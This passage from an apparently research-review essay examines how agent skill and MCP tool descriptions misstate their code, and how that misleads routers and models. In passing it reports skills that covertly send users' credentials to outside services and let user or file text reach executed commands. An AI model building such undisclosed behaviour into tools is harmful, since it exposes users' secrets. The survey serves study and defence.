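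A search found no repeat of this measurement with models from 2025 or 2026. *ReFEree* (2026) proposes a newer way to judge whether code summaries are factually consistent. Kang and colleagues' error rates apply only to the models they tested, and current models probably misread short methods less often. It is harder to guess how much they have improved at describing code when they can't see its purpose or the functions it calls.

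### Counts from MCP servers

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 had no description. The researchers suspect that some developers don't realize that one common way of registering a tool uses its docstring as the description. For the remaining 17,030, a program collected each tool's code and the helper functions it called, up to three levels down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the code with the description.

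The model found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions. They were spread over 775 servers, 35% of the total, but 183 of these servers, each with three or more inconsistent tools, accounted for 60% of the cases. Servers with several inconsistent tools also tended to repeat the same type of mismatch, perhaps because their developers reused templates and followed the same habits. A model that writes a whole skill library with one prompt might also repeat its errors, although the study doesn't test this.

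To check the results, the researchers labelled 200 tools that the model had flagged and 200 that it had not. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the unflagged tools were inconsistent. Even a low miss rate matters because there were about eight times as many unflagged tools as flagged ones. If 2.5% of all the unflagged tools were inconsistent, that would add nearly 380 cases and bring the share of inconsistent tools to about 13%. This correction is rough because it depends on only five tools.

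Over-promises were the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter. One such tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file but uploaded it to an outside service. Shi and colleagues also count vague descriptions such as "Process some data", so their total is somewhat broader than a count of mismatches.

Another count gives a different picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025. They had GPT-4o mini, a small model, compare descriptions with code and list any problems, which they grouped into 18 categories. The largest, with 7,894 cases, was repeated tool names. This is the source of the paper's figure of 73%, but two servers can both offer an accurate `read_file`, so a repeated name is not a mismatch. These categories are closer:

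| Problem | Cases | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 | Contradiction |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 | Omission, not always a mismatch |
| Unclear limits on what the tool does | 1,137 | Vague text |
| Undeclared behaviour | 931 | Under-promise |
| Missing side effects | 773 | Under-promise |
| Behaviour that does not exist | 572 | Over-promise |
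| Wrong parameter type | 203 | Contradiction |
| Inconsistent behaviour | 72 | Contradiction |

One tool can have several problems, so adding up the rows doesn't give the share of faulty tools. The paper also calls what it counts "servers" in some places and "tools" in others.

In these figures, undeclared behaviour is more common than described behaviour that is missing from the code, whereas Shi and colleagues found that over-promises were the most common. The mix of programming languages or the models that did the judging could explain the difference. Neither study supports a firm conclusion about which direction is more common. Both compared text with code without running the tools, so they could also miss errors that depend on the environment.

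### Undisclosed behaviour in published skills

He, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant count for skill libraries in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* They gathered skills from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community collections in March 2026, removed duplicates and kept the 4,556 that included both a SKILL.md file and program code. They checked whether the code did anything relevant to security that SKILL.md did not cover, such as reading passwords, contacting outside services or running system commands.

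Two researchers reviewed every skill without seeing each other's judgements or the results of the team's automatic checker. They confirmed that 428 skills, or 9.4% of the total, were inconsistent. The checker had caught 413 of these. In about half of the 413, the code read a credential, such as the key to a paid service, and sent it to an outside service with no mention of this in SKILL.md. In another 91, text from the user or from local files could end up in a command that the computer ran.

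A further 1,106 skills had descriptions that were less detailed than the code. For example, SKILL.md might mention a report but not the file name the code saves it under. He and colleagues don't count these as inconsistencies, and few callers would need to know such details. Combining the two groups would give about a third of all skills, but most of those would have harmlessly abstract descriptions.

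Two features of the review call for some caution. Each reviewer got through the 4,556 skills in about nine working days, or roughly one a minute, which is quick for skills that may contain several files of code. The reviewers also put exactly the same 1,106 skills in the coarser group as the checker did, which is surprising because the choice is often a matter of judgement.

The 9.4% is close to Shi et al.'s figure for tools, but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure. He et al. count only undisclosed behaviour that bears on security, so they would not count a skill that lacks a promised backup or sorts its files in the wrong order. They also treat the whole SKILL.md file as the description, so a warning far down the file counts as disclosure even though an agent choosing a skill has not read it yet. Another study, of 575 skills, found some kind of inconsistency in about two thirds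 of them, which suggests how much the rate depends on the definition and the sample.

### The missing figure for model-written skills

None of these counts separates text written by models from text written by people. Public collections contain both, and Ma and colleagues say that people still write most high-quality skills by hand. The counts also give every published skill equal weight, regardless of how often agents call it.

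Existing research on model-written skills measures how the skills affect performance, not how often their descriptions are wrong. Huang and colleagues had five models write skills from the runs of six agents, sometimes their own, in five areas including household tasks, spreadsheets and software repair. Each agent then tried new tasks with and without the skills written from its runs. The skills improved results in 75% of the 150 combinations of writer, agent and area, and made them worse in most of the rest. In the simulated household tasks, they made results worse in 47% of combinations. Models that were good at a task didn't always write good skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the best unaided score on spreadsheets, but its skills gave the smallest average improvement there.

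A bad skill in this experiment could have had a false description, or accurate text that gave unhelpful advice. The results don't show which, because Huang and colleagues deliberately scored skills by their effect on performance and not by their text. They also put the skill directly into the agent's prompt, so the agent never had to choose it from a library, which is where a misleading name or description usually causes harm.

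Other papers also measure agents' performance without checking whether skill descriptions are accurate. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compares skills with other ways of reusing the same experience, and measures how well agents then carry out tasks. *SKILL-DISCO* reports success rates and the number of steps agents take. A search found no study that scores the accuracy of descriptions in a library written entirely by models.

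The existing figures may not hold for private, model-written libraries, where the rate of wrong descriptions could be well above or below 10%. The MCP and skill counts include only what people chose to publish. A model that writes a description from finished code, as in Voyager, is less likely than a developer who writes the description first to describe features that nobody built. But an agent that keeps repairing and merging its own skills has many more chances to make old descriptions false.

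## Choosing a skill by its name and description

When an agent has hundreds of skills, a component called the *router* picks which ones to use for a task. The router may be a search model that compares texts, as in Voyager, or a language model that reads a list of skills, as in the Agent Skills format. Both usually rely on names and descriptions, so a wrong description can lead the router to pick the wrong skill and leave a better one unused.

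### Searching by similarity

A search-based router begins by computing an embedding of each skill's text and storing it. When a request comes in, the router computes an embedding $q$ of the request and compares it with each stored embedding $d$. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

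The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The router then sorts the skills by score and keeps the $k$ highest (five in Voyager), which is called top-$k$ selection.

Systems with large libraries often add a *reranker*, a second model that takes the request together with one candidate skill and scores how well they match. It is too slow to run on the whole library, but it can pick up details that separate embeddings of the request and the skill lose.

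Nothing in the formula depends on whether the skill's text is true.

### Choosing from a list

When a language model is the router, the agent's software gives it the request along with the names and descriptions of the skills, and the model outputs the names of the skills to use. *SKILL++* (2026), a study of routing in growing libraries, splits this into two calls. The model picks ten skills from the whole list in the first call and ranks them in the second, and the top five count as its choice. It sees at most the first 300 characters of each description.

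A skill's name can strongly affect whether a model chooses it correctly. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced the function and parameter names in a test set with random strings but left the descriptions complete. A small model trained to call functions then did much worse. They also trained their own models on functions with scrambled names, which forced the models to use the descriptions, and these models lost much less accuracy on the same test. Such training should help when a skill has a misleading name but an accurate description, but not when the description is false.

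Small models from 2024 are a weak guide to current ones, but names still affected Claude Haiku 4.5, the main router in *SKILL++*. When *SKILL++* gave clearer names to 81 skills whose names overlapped with earlier ones, the router found every required skill for 11 more of the 198 test queries. When a meaningless unique suffix was added instead, the router did so for one fewer query than with the original names, so the benefit came from what the new names meant.

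### A wine glass and two skills

Suppose someone asks the household robot to "put the wine glass down without breaking it". Its library contains `place_gently`, which claims to sense contact but drops things from 2 cm. It also contains a skill that does sense contact, under a dull name:

- `place_gently`: "Lowers the object until contact is felt, then releases."
- `move_z_f2`: "Moves down until the force sensor reads 2 N, then opens the gripper."

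Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one has a clear meaning. For this example, three invented numbers will do. They stand for how much a text is about putting things down, about taking care, and about measurements and machinery. The request is $(3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5. The router embeds the name and description together:

| Text in the library | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
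|---|---|---|
| `place_gently`, original description | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| `place_gently`, corrected description | (6, 2, 3) | 0.74 |
| renamed `release_above`, corrected description | (4, 0, 3) | 0.48 |
| `move_z_f2`, original description | (4, 2, 4) | 0.67 |
| renamed `set_down_fragile`, fuller description | (4, 4, 2) | 0.93 |

For the first row, the calculation is $(3\times4 + 4\times3 + 0\times0)/(5\times5) = 24/25$.

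With the original texts, `place_gently` scores 0.96 and the force-sensing skill, `move_z_f2`, scores 0.67, so the robot uses `place_gently` and drops the glass. Changing the description of `place_gently` to "Releases the object 2 cm above the target" lowers its score to 0.74. It still ranks first because its name contains "gently" and the text of `move_z_f2` doesn't mention care. The force-sensing skill ranks first only after someone also renames `place_gently`.

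Improving the better skill's name and description also works, but only if the false description is corrected too. If the force-sensing skill is renamed `set_down_fragile` and described as "Sets fragile objects down by lowering them until the force sensor detects contact," its score rises to 0.93. This is higher than the score of `place_gently` with a corrected description, but slightly lower than that skill's score with its original false description, which is closer to the request.

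A language model might do better with the corrected texts, because it could work out that releasing a wine glass 2 cm above a table is risky, whatever the skill is called. The original texts give it no such clue, since both describe stopping at contact and one also says "gently". Even a more capable router can't tell from a plausible but false description that the code does something else.

A larger $k$ would also help the search, since a router that returns five skills would probably return both of these. The agent would then have to choose between them using the same two descriptions, unless it read the code.

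### False, incomplete and indistinguishable descriptions

A false description can cause a skill to be chosen for requests it can't serve, as happens with `place_gently` here. It may be chosen over a skill that would have worked.

An incomplete description more often leads an agent to miss a suitable skill. The description of `move_z_f2` is true but doesn't mention that the skill is suitable for fragile things, so the router doesn't choose it when a request involves them. But when a description leaves out a side effect, as in `read_inbox`, an agent may choose the skill when it shouldn't.

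A description can also be true and reasonably complete but fit another skill equally well. *SKILL++* gives the example of a skill for writing AI papers, which the router chooses correctly until someone adds a skill for writing biology papers with the same name and description. The router then picks the biology skill for an AI paper. Comparing the first skill's name and description with its body would not reveal the problem, because they are still accurate. Whether a description distinguishes its skill from others depends on the rest of the library, so it can change whenever someone adds a skill.

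In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) tested what happens when two skills cover the same work. The test library first held a skill for recording expenses and an unrelated skill. Kang then replaced the unrelated skill with a near-synonym of the expense skill, keeping the text the same length. The 32 test requests formed 16 pairs, each asking for the same thing in different words, such as "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase". The model went to the wrong skill first in 15 of the 32 cases, compared with none before the change. In half of the pairs, its choice depended on the wording.

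Vague descriptions had a similar effect. In a library of about 16 skills, Kang replaced clear conditions for using each skill with bland labels. Routing conflicts then occurred in 30 of 32 tasks, up from 3, and the model loaded 3.7 times as much skill text per task. Its success rate fell by only about 3 percentage points, or one task, apparently because it usually recovered by opening more than one skill. These are small tests by a single author, designed to provoke confusion, so they are better evidence of how the errors happen than of how often. When Kang made two skills claim the same operations and asked the model to check for conflicts, the model reported the overlap in 14 of 16 cases, but the overlap caused a problem in only 3 of 32 ordinary tasks.

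### What short descriptions leave out

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, measured how much worse a router performs when it can't see a skill's body. They started with 87 tasks from SkillsBench, where experts had matched tasks with the skills they need, and dropped 12 that needed only generic skills for handling file types. Of the 75 remaining tasks, 24 need one skill and 51 need several.

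The router had to find the right skills among 78,361, most of them from a public collection. A harder version of the test added 780 distractors that a language model wrote to look relevant but solve a different problem. For a task that needs speech transcribed, for example, one distractor synchronizes subtitles with a video. The main measure is how often the router ranks a correct skill first, averaged over the two versions. If a task needs several skills, ranking any one of them first counts.

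Hiding the skills' bodies lowered a small embedding model's score from 56.0% to 18.7%, a larger one's from 64.0% to 25.3%, and the larger one's with a reranker from 68.0% to 24.0%. Almost every skill had a description, so missing descriptions don't explain these drops. But the median description had 21 words, compared with 704 in the median body.

To find out whether better descriptions would help, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write a new description of 40 to 60 words for each correct skill. The model used the skill's name, old description and body, and did not see the test query. The table shows the results for three systems, each consisting of an embedding model and a reranker:

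| System | Original name and description | Description rewritten from the body | Name, description and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models, 1.2 billion parameters | 26.7% | 56.7% | 64.0% |
| Standard models, 16 billion parameters | 24.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| SkillRouter, 1.2 billion parameters | 27.3% | 52.7% | 74.0% |

The new descriptions recovered more than half of the loss in each case, but reading the body was still 7 to 21 points better. The test also favored the new descriptions, because only the correct skills received them. The other 78,000 or so kept their old text, which may have made the correct ones stand out. In a real library, every skill's description would improve at once.

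Some of the drop seems to come from the models and not the descriptions. Zheng and colleagues trained one copy of the small embedding model on names and descriptions alone and another on all the text, using the same 37,979 examples. The first reached 51.3% and the second 65.3%. That 14-point gap is still large, but much smaller than the untrained model's 37 points. The first copy also did worse with the rewritten descriptions, falling to 32.0%. It may have adapted to the style of the old descriptions, though the experiment doesn't show why its score fell.

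With only 75 queries, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and SkillRouter's six-point lead over the larger standard system amounts to four or five queries. But a fall of 37 points is too large to be chance. A second set of 256 queries, written by a language model, showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Rewritten descriptions beat the originals by 9 to 14 points for the three systems, and reading the body added another 5 to 12 points.

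The benchmark's labels are also imperfect. *The Router Within* (2026) points out that public libraries often hold several skills for the same job, but the benchmark may list only one as correct. It then marks a router wrong for picking an equally good alternative. One library held two skills called `mcp-builder`, and judges preferred the unlisted one. This problem probably makes scores too low whether or not the router sees the skill's body, but its effect on the difference between those scores is unclear.

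The experiment is about missing information. Zheng and colleagues did not check whether the original descriptions were false, and the same drop could occur in a library where every description was true. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to use the body as the source of truth when rewriting, so it may have corrected some false claims while adding detail, and the results don't separate those two effects.

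### How new skills displace old ones

*SKILL++* considers both false descriptions and competing skills. It used 198 programming queries that each needed three to five skills. The library started with 27 skills and grew to 731 over ten sessions. Most of the added skills resembled ones the queries needed, but GPT-5.5 had checked that the added skills could not replace the needed ones. A query counted as fully served if all its required skills were among the five the router chose.

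With the original descriptions, the share of queries fully served fell from 92.5% after the first additions to 36.4% at the end. Of 115 queries that the router handled correctly when their skills first became available, 62 later failed, although neither the router nor the required skills had changed.

The proposed remedy rewrites the name and description of each new skill as it arrives. It has three parts:

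1. The system finds the earlier skill with the most similar name and description, using cosine similarity. A language model reads passages from both bodies and writes a new description that leads with what sets the new skill apart.
2. It adds a short note of related work that the skill does not cover. To choose what to mention, it compares the skills' descriptions and also the sorts of requests they might serve.
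3. If the new skill's name overlaps with an earlier one, a model proposes a more specific name.

After these changes, the router fully served 76.3% of queries in the 731-skill library. The new skills ranked first for 56.9% of requests written from their own bodies, compared with 51.9% before, so they did not become harder to find.

In the study's terms, a skill overclaims when its description promises more than its body covers, and underclaims when it promises less. An overclaiming skill is chosen for requests that other skills should handle, and an underclaiming one is passed over for requests it should handle itself. For example, the description of one skill for the charting library matplotlib promised animation, which its body never covered. *SKILL++* therefore instructs the model to base every claim in the new description on the skill's own body. However, the system doesn't automatically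 check that the model has done so. It checks only the description's length and whether it mentions the rival skill. The model also reads at most the first 1,600 characters of the body, so it could misjudge what comes later.

The method changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from accuracy. A simpler version wrote each new description from the skill's own body, without comparing it with competing skills. This raised the share of queries fully served from 36.4% to 44.4%, a fifth of the full method's gain. Part of that fifth probably came from adding useful detail rather than removing false claims. The other four-fifths came from comparing skills, adding exclusions and changing names.

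The study's error counts suggest the same. With the original descriptions, the router missed 200 required skills in the largest library. Language models judging these errors attributed 19 of them to new skills whose descriptions misstated their bodies. After the full rewrite, they attributed none to this cause. The study also audited 85 new skills that the router had chosen and found 18 whose descriptions misstated the body, all by overclaiming. This rate does not apply to the whole library, because a skill that overclaims is more likely to be chosen and therefore audited.

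The benefit of rewriting also depends on the skill library and the router. Adding 679 random skills instead of similar ones lowered the share of queries fully served only from 97.0% to 84.3% with the original descriptions. With similar skills added, GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger router than Claude Haiku 4.5, still served 76.8% of queries, and rewriting raised this to 88.4%. Better selection didn't always lead to much better work. In a test with 87 skills and the coding agent Codex, rewriting raised the share fully served from 33.3% to 77.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but its programs passed the hidden tests only 4 percentage points more often. The model may already have known how to use most of the programming libraries the skills describe.

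Notes on what a skill doesn't cover may not always help. In *SKILL++*, adding only these notes raised the share fully served from 36.4% to 49.5%. But when Kang added "not for" labels to a small collection, the success rate fell from 91.0% to 85.7%. Kang attributes the drop to the labels setting a boundary without making it clearer when to use the skill. The two tests used different libraries and models, so neither settles whether such notes help in general.

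### Routers that read the code

One response is to have the router read each skill's body instead of relying on the description alone. Zheng and colleagues show that this can be practical. Their system, SkillRouter, computes embeddings in advance from each skill's name, description and body. For each request, it retrieves 20 candidates and reranks them. The median request took about half a second on one graphics processor, using about 20 GB of its memory. Without the reranker, it took about 20 milliseconds. The system ranked a correct skill first for 74.0% of the queries, compared with 27.3% when it used only names and descriptions.

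A general-purpose language model couldn't choose a skill by reading the whole library, because 80,000 bodies of median length would total about 55 million words. Even SkillRouter reads only the first 2,500 characters of a body when it computes the embedding and the first 2,000 when it reranks. That is perhaps 400 words, so it misses part of most bodies, and the missed part could easily include a line that deletes files.

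Representing a skill's whole body with one embedding also loses information. *SkillRep* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this dilution, because the part relevant to a request gets mixed with everything else. *Beyond Task-Only Matching* (2026) tries to avoid it by dividing each skill into passages and searching those, so the router can find a single decisive condition, such as a software requirement, that appears in the body but not in the description.

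Training a router to read skill bodies doesn't guarantee that it will work on another library. Sun and colleagues ran SkillRouter's embedding model on SRA-Bench, a set of 5,400 requests, and it put a correct skill first for 33.9% of them. The same model did so for 49.0% before Zheng and colleagues trained it. On *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with 4,392 test requests, the training raised the score from 58.5% to 74.3%. A language model wrote those requests from the skills, so their wording stays close to the skills' text.

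Similarity search is also limited as a way to catch false descriptions because the bodies in these libraries are largely written instructions. The search finds text on the same subject as the request, but it doesn't check whether a script does what the instructions say. The body of `place_gently` is full of words about objects, surfaces and grippers, but the important fact is that it never calls a sensor. An embedding of the code might show that absence only faintly, if at all. A language model that read the function could notice the missing call, but only if it checked for it.

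An agent may choose the wrong skill even when the router ranks the skills correctly. Suppose a router reads the code and puts `move_z_f2` first and `place_gently` second. If it passes only their names and descriptions to the agent, the agent may still choose `place_gently`, because its false description seems to match the task better. Agents usually choose from names and descriptions alone. When Zheng and colleagues tested their router, SkillRouter, with four coding agents, the software gave the agents the name and description of each skill the router had found. SkillRouter raised the average success rate by only about 2 percentage points over the strongest standard router, and they didn't test whether this gain was statistically significant.

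In *SKILL++*, training the search model on new skills raised the share of queries with all the required skills among its 50 candidates from 77.8% to 91.8%. But the language model that made the final choice still read the original names and descriptions, and only 67.8% of queries ended up with all the skills they required. The search model did not read the skills' bodies either, but the same problem would arise at the final step even if it had.

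### Skills that do not fit the task

A router can also choose a skill that is on the right subject but wrong for the task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for agent failures caused by skills. They ran the same task with the same agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode software, and changed only the skill. If the agent failed with one skill but succeeded with no skill or a different one, they treated the failure as a candidate. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they had 125 failures and assigned each a main cause.

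Only two of the 125 cases came from a name or description that was misleading about when the skill applied. In the published example, a skill for building applications that search documents led the agent to treat a task on a software library as out of scope and leave out example files that the task required. In 86 cases, the skill looked relevant but caused the agent to build something incorrectly, leave out a required part or spend too long on the procedure. In another 24, the agent put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 the skill caused problems with the software environment.

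This is good evidence that skills can do plenty of harm after the agent has found one on the right subject, but much weaker evidence that misleading descriptions rarely matter. Dong and colleagues took their extra skills from public sites and kept only those whose names and descriptions closely resembled a skill already chosen for the task. The agent could decline to load a skill but did not have to pick one from thousands, so the setup removed most of the opportunities for a bad choice.

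The study also didn't compare each skill's description with its body. In one of the 86 cases, the task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent following the skill gave a plain ratio, 100 times too small. If the skill's description specified percentages but its instructions produced ratios, the failure would also involve a mismatch, but the study classified it only as the agent filling in the required figure incorrectly.

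## What models do when the text and the code disagree

Once an agent has chosen a skill, the model can often see the skill's code as well as its name and description. If the code and the text disagree, the model might rely on the code, rely on the text, or miss the mismatch. Some experiments test this by asking a model what a misnamed piece of code does. Others give an agent a faulty skill and a task, then check the result.

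### Programs with borrowed names

One way to set text against code is to give a program the names from a different program. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this with a method they call Face/Off. They consistently renamed the functions, parameters and variables defined in each program, so it ran exactly as before. The models saw each program in four versions:

- with its original names
- with names of similar meaning
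- with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`
- with names from a randomly chosen, unrelated program

The placeholders act as a control. Renaming removes useful information and makes code look unusual, and either could lower a model's accuracy even if the new names didn't mislead it. Placeholders have both effects but don't suggest a different purpose. If a model does worse with borrowed names than with placeholders, the likely cause is the meaning of the borrowed names.

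In the most direct test, a model saw a program whose names came from another program and had to choose the correct description of it from two options. The wrong option described the program the names came from. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
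| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could tell what the code did without relying on its names. With borrowed names, the same three chose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time.

The borrowed names had a weaker effect when models wrote their own summaries. These summaries were closer to the other program's description than to a random one, but closest to the correct description. Borrowed names also affected how models finished partly written functions. GPT-4o mini's completions passed their tests 88% of the time with the original names, 84% with placeholders and 73% with borrowed names. In one example, GPT-3.5 received the start of a function named `even_odd_count` that calculates how far numbers lie from their mean. It wrote the rest of the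 function to count even and odd numbers.

When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, changing the function name harmed the summaries more than changing a parameter or variable name, although the function name usually appeared only once. In systems like Voyager, a skill's name is a function name.

Names mattered much less when a few lines of code were enough to answer the question. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the nearby code made it clear. A misleading variable name changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. So if asked how far above the target `place_gently` opens the gripper, a model would probably answer 2 cm. But it might still write that the function sets things down gently if asked for a summary.

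Warning the models that names might be wrong, or telling them to replace the names with placeholders first, recovered only part of the lost summary quality. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept false names when it rewrote deliberately scrambled code. When the code was readable, the only false information it carried over was one wrong constant.

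### Predicting what misnamed code returns

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three large open models on summarizing programs and predicting their output for a given input. A summary depends partly on what the program is for, and names are legitimate evidence of that, but predicting output should depend only on the code.

Summaries of classes (bundles of related functions) became much worse when placeholders replaced the names. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. Given a Minesweeper game without its original names, GPT-4o described the updates to a grid line by line without recognizing the game. Summaries of solutions to programming puzzles changed little, probably because such code already uses short names like `n` and its structure reveals the algorithm.

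For output prediction, Le and colleagues used 37 complex classes and 96 complex puzzle solutions, and told the models to work through the code step by step. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct first answers was:

| Names in the code | Classes | Puzzle solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 90% |
| Placeholders | 81% | 83% |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 83% | 81% |
| Lookalike strings of characters | 76% | 76% |
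| Misleading names | 81% | 87% |

The misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, did no more harm on average than placeholders. This differs from the result with borrowed names, and a likely reason is that the tasks were different. A model has to attend to each operation when it works through the code on a specific input, but it can choose between two descriptions from a general impression.

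Part of the drop in accuracy may occur because misleading names make models less likely to recall memorized answers, rather than because the models misunderstand the code. When the researchers changed the inputs to the puzzle solutions, GPT-4o gave the answer to the old input 13 times with the original names but only twice with misleading ones, apparently because the familiar names helped it recall an answer from its training data. A skill newly written by an agent is less likely to be in that data, so its original name would probably help less with recall.

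### Misleading names and confident errors

People can also misread misnamed code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small models on the same 20 short functions that 50 computer science undergraduates had worked on in an earlier study. The task was again to predict the output.

| Names in the code | Most experienced students | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
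|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Uninformative | 44% | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading | 56% | 52% | 34% |

The most experienced students did best with misleading names, while the two strongest models did clearly worse with them. One weak model improved over its original score, but only from 9% to 13%. The experienced students may have become suspicious of the names and traced the code more carefully, but the percentages imply that they gave only 27 answers in the misleading condition, so their better result could be chance. Beginners and intermediate students did worse with misleading names than with the original ones.

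The same paper used 50 further problems to examine whether false names make models confidently wrong. It measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the words in its own answer. With misleading names, confidence in wrong answers fell on 26 problems and rose on 24. Confident errors were most common when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model's uncertainty was also concentrated on the names. In those cases, accuracy was 21% and 10% of answers (only eight of 80) were confidently wrong, compared with 32% and 5% when both measures were low.

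False text doesn't always change what a model does. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) gave models comments to use while writing code. Correct comments raised their success rate by an average of 17.2%. Comments describing a wrong solution to the same problem left it unchanged, and coherent comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8%.

### Inconsistencies in 575 skills

In these experiments, researchers misnamed the code on purpose, and the models had no larger task to finish. Fan and colleagues studied faults that were already in real skills, then had agents use some of those skills. They collected 488 skills from popular GitHub repositories and 87 from SkillsBench. Their auditing program checked the files in each skill against each other and against the skill's requirements, using fixed rules for some checks and language models for others. Two of the researchers reviewed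 the program's reports, and a third settled disagreements.

They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. At least one appeared in 67.4% of the GitHub skills and 64.4% of those from SkillsBench, but a majority were not mismatches between text and code:

| What disagrees | GitHub | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Text and code: over-promise | 250 | 73 |
| Text and code: contradiction | 93 | 16 |
| Text and code: under-promise | 1 | 1 |
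| One document and another | 312 | 45 |
| The skill and its environment | 366 | 25 |

Conflicts with the environment include dead links and outside services that have changed. Only 434 of the findings, or 37%, were conflicts between text and code. About two thirds of the skills contained only documents, which limited the number of such conflicts. Under-promises are almost absent because the auditing program ignored them by default, so the counts would miss a skill like `read_inbox`, which deletes messages although its text doesn't mention this.

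A skill for drawing charts with the D3 software library had several of these faults. Its documentation gave the library version as 6 in one place and 7.9.0 in another. The text also required the data to be sorted before drawing, but an example script didn't sort it, so the same data in a different order could produce a different chart.

### What happened when researchers repaired the skills

An inconsistency does no harm if no task uses the part of the skill that contains it. Fan and colleagues therefore built 49 tasks, each around one confirmed fault in a GitHub skill. The simplest way to do each task used the faulty part, and the input was large enough that working around the skill would take more effort than using it. A program checked the agent's output, and the score was the share of checks passed.

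Dong and colleagues point out that a failed run with a skill doesn't prove the skill caused the failure, since the agent, the test or chance could also explain it. Fan and colleagues ran each task without the skill, with the original skill, and with a copy with only the chosen fault repaired. They repeated every combination three times with each of three models.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
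|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the skill | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.689 |
| Score with the original skill | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.870 |
| Score with the repaired skill | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.893 |
| Gain from repair | 0.136 | 0.085 | 0.023 |
| Tasks better / same / worse after repair | 30 / 10 / 9 | 26 / 9 / 14 | 13 / 30 / 6 |
| Runs that followed the fault into failure | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Runs that recovered | 27% | 22% | 56% |

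Even with their faults, the original skills raised scores by about 0.2, so discarding every skill with a known inconsistency would have hurt these agents more than keeping them. Repairing the skills produced a further useful gain for Haiku and Qwen but very little for DeepSeek.

These gains don't measure the value of an accurate description, because when text and code disagreed, Fan and colleagues worked out what the skill was meant to do and changed the code to do it. They narrowed the text only when the code could not be made to do what the text described. For `place_gently`, their method would add contact sensing and leave the docstring unchanged.

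### Following a fault into failure

The agent read some part of the skill in 97.1% of the 441 runs with the original skills, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterwards. Fan and colleagues counted a run as following the fault if the faulty behaviour reached the output and a related check failed with the original skill but passed with the repaired one. They counted a run as recovering if the agent triggered the fault but still passed the checks.

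Following the fault lowered scores by an average of 0.366 points. Multiplying this by each model's share of such runs gives losses of about 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04, close to the measured gains from repair. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run counted as following the fault only if repair fixed a failed check. Some of these runs may have failed by chance and succeeded by chance on the next attempt. The paper states that DeepSeek followed faults 4.9 times less often than Haiku, but its counts of 18 and 44 runs give a ratio of about 2.4.

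Over-promises accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which the agent followed a fault and failed. When a skill over-promised, Haiku followed the fault in 50% of runs and DeepSeek in 22%. When text and code contradicted each other, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. A contradiction gives the model two statements to compare, while an over-promise requires it to notice that something is missing from the code. That would explain the difference, but the 18 runs cover only two tasks, with nine runs each.

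Agents spent an average of 12.3 turns, more than a quarter of the run, on the wrong path before recovering. Even so, agents in these cases used more tokens with the repaired skill, apparently because it led them to do more work.

In another 103 runs, a related check failed with both versions of the skill. Repair reduced the number of failed checks in 38 of these runs and left it unchanged in 37. In the other 28, it made the result worse, by an average of 0.380 points. These 28 runs came mostly from a few tasks, including one on PDF forms. Fan and colleagues suggest that removing one inconsistency can lead an agent to take different steps that cause new problems, so even a correct repair needs testing.

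The failure rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to trigger the faults. They also chose faults that they could repair with a small edit and test with a program, which leaves out vaguer ones. The three models were small or inexpensive by the standards of 2026, and DeepSeek ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode. The overall gains combine results for all kinds of inconsistency, so they don't show how much harm came from text that misdescribed code.

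### The argument from stronger models

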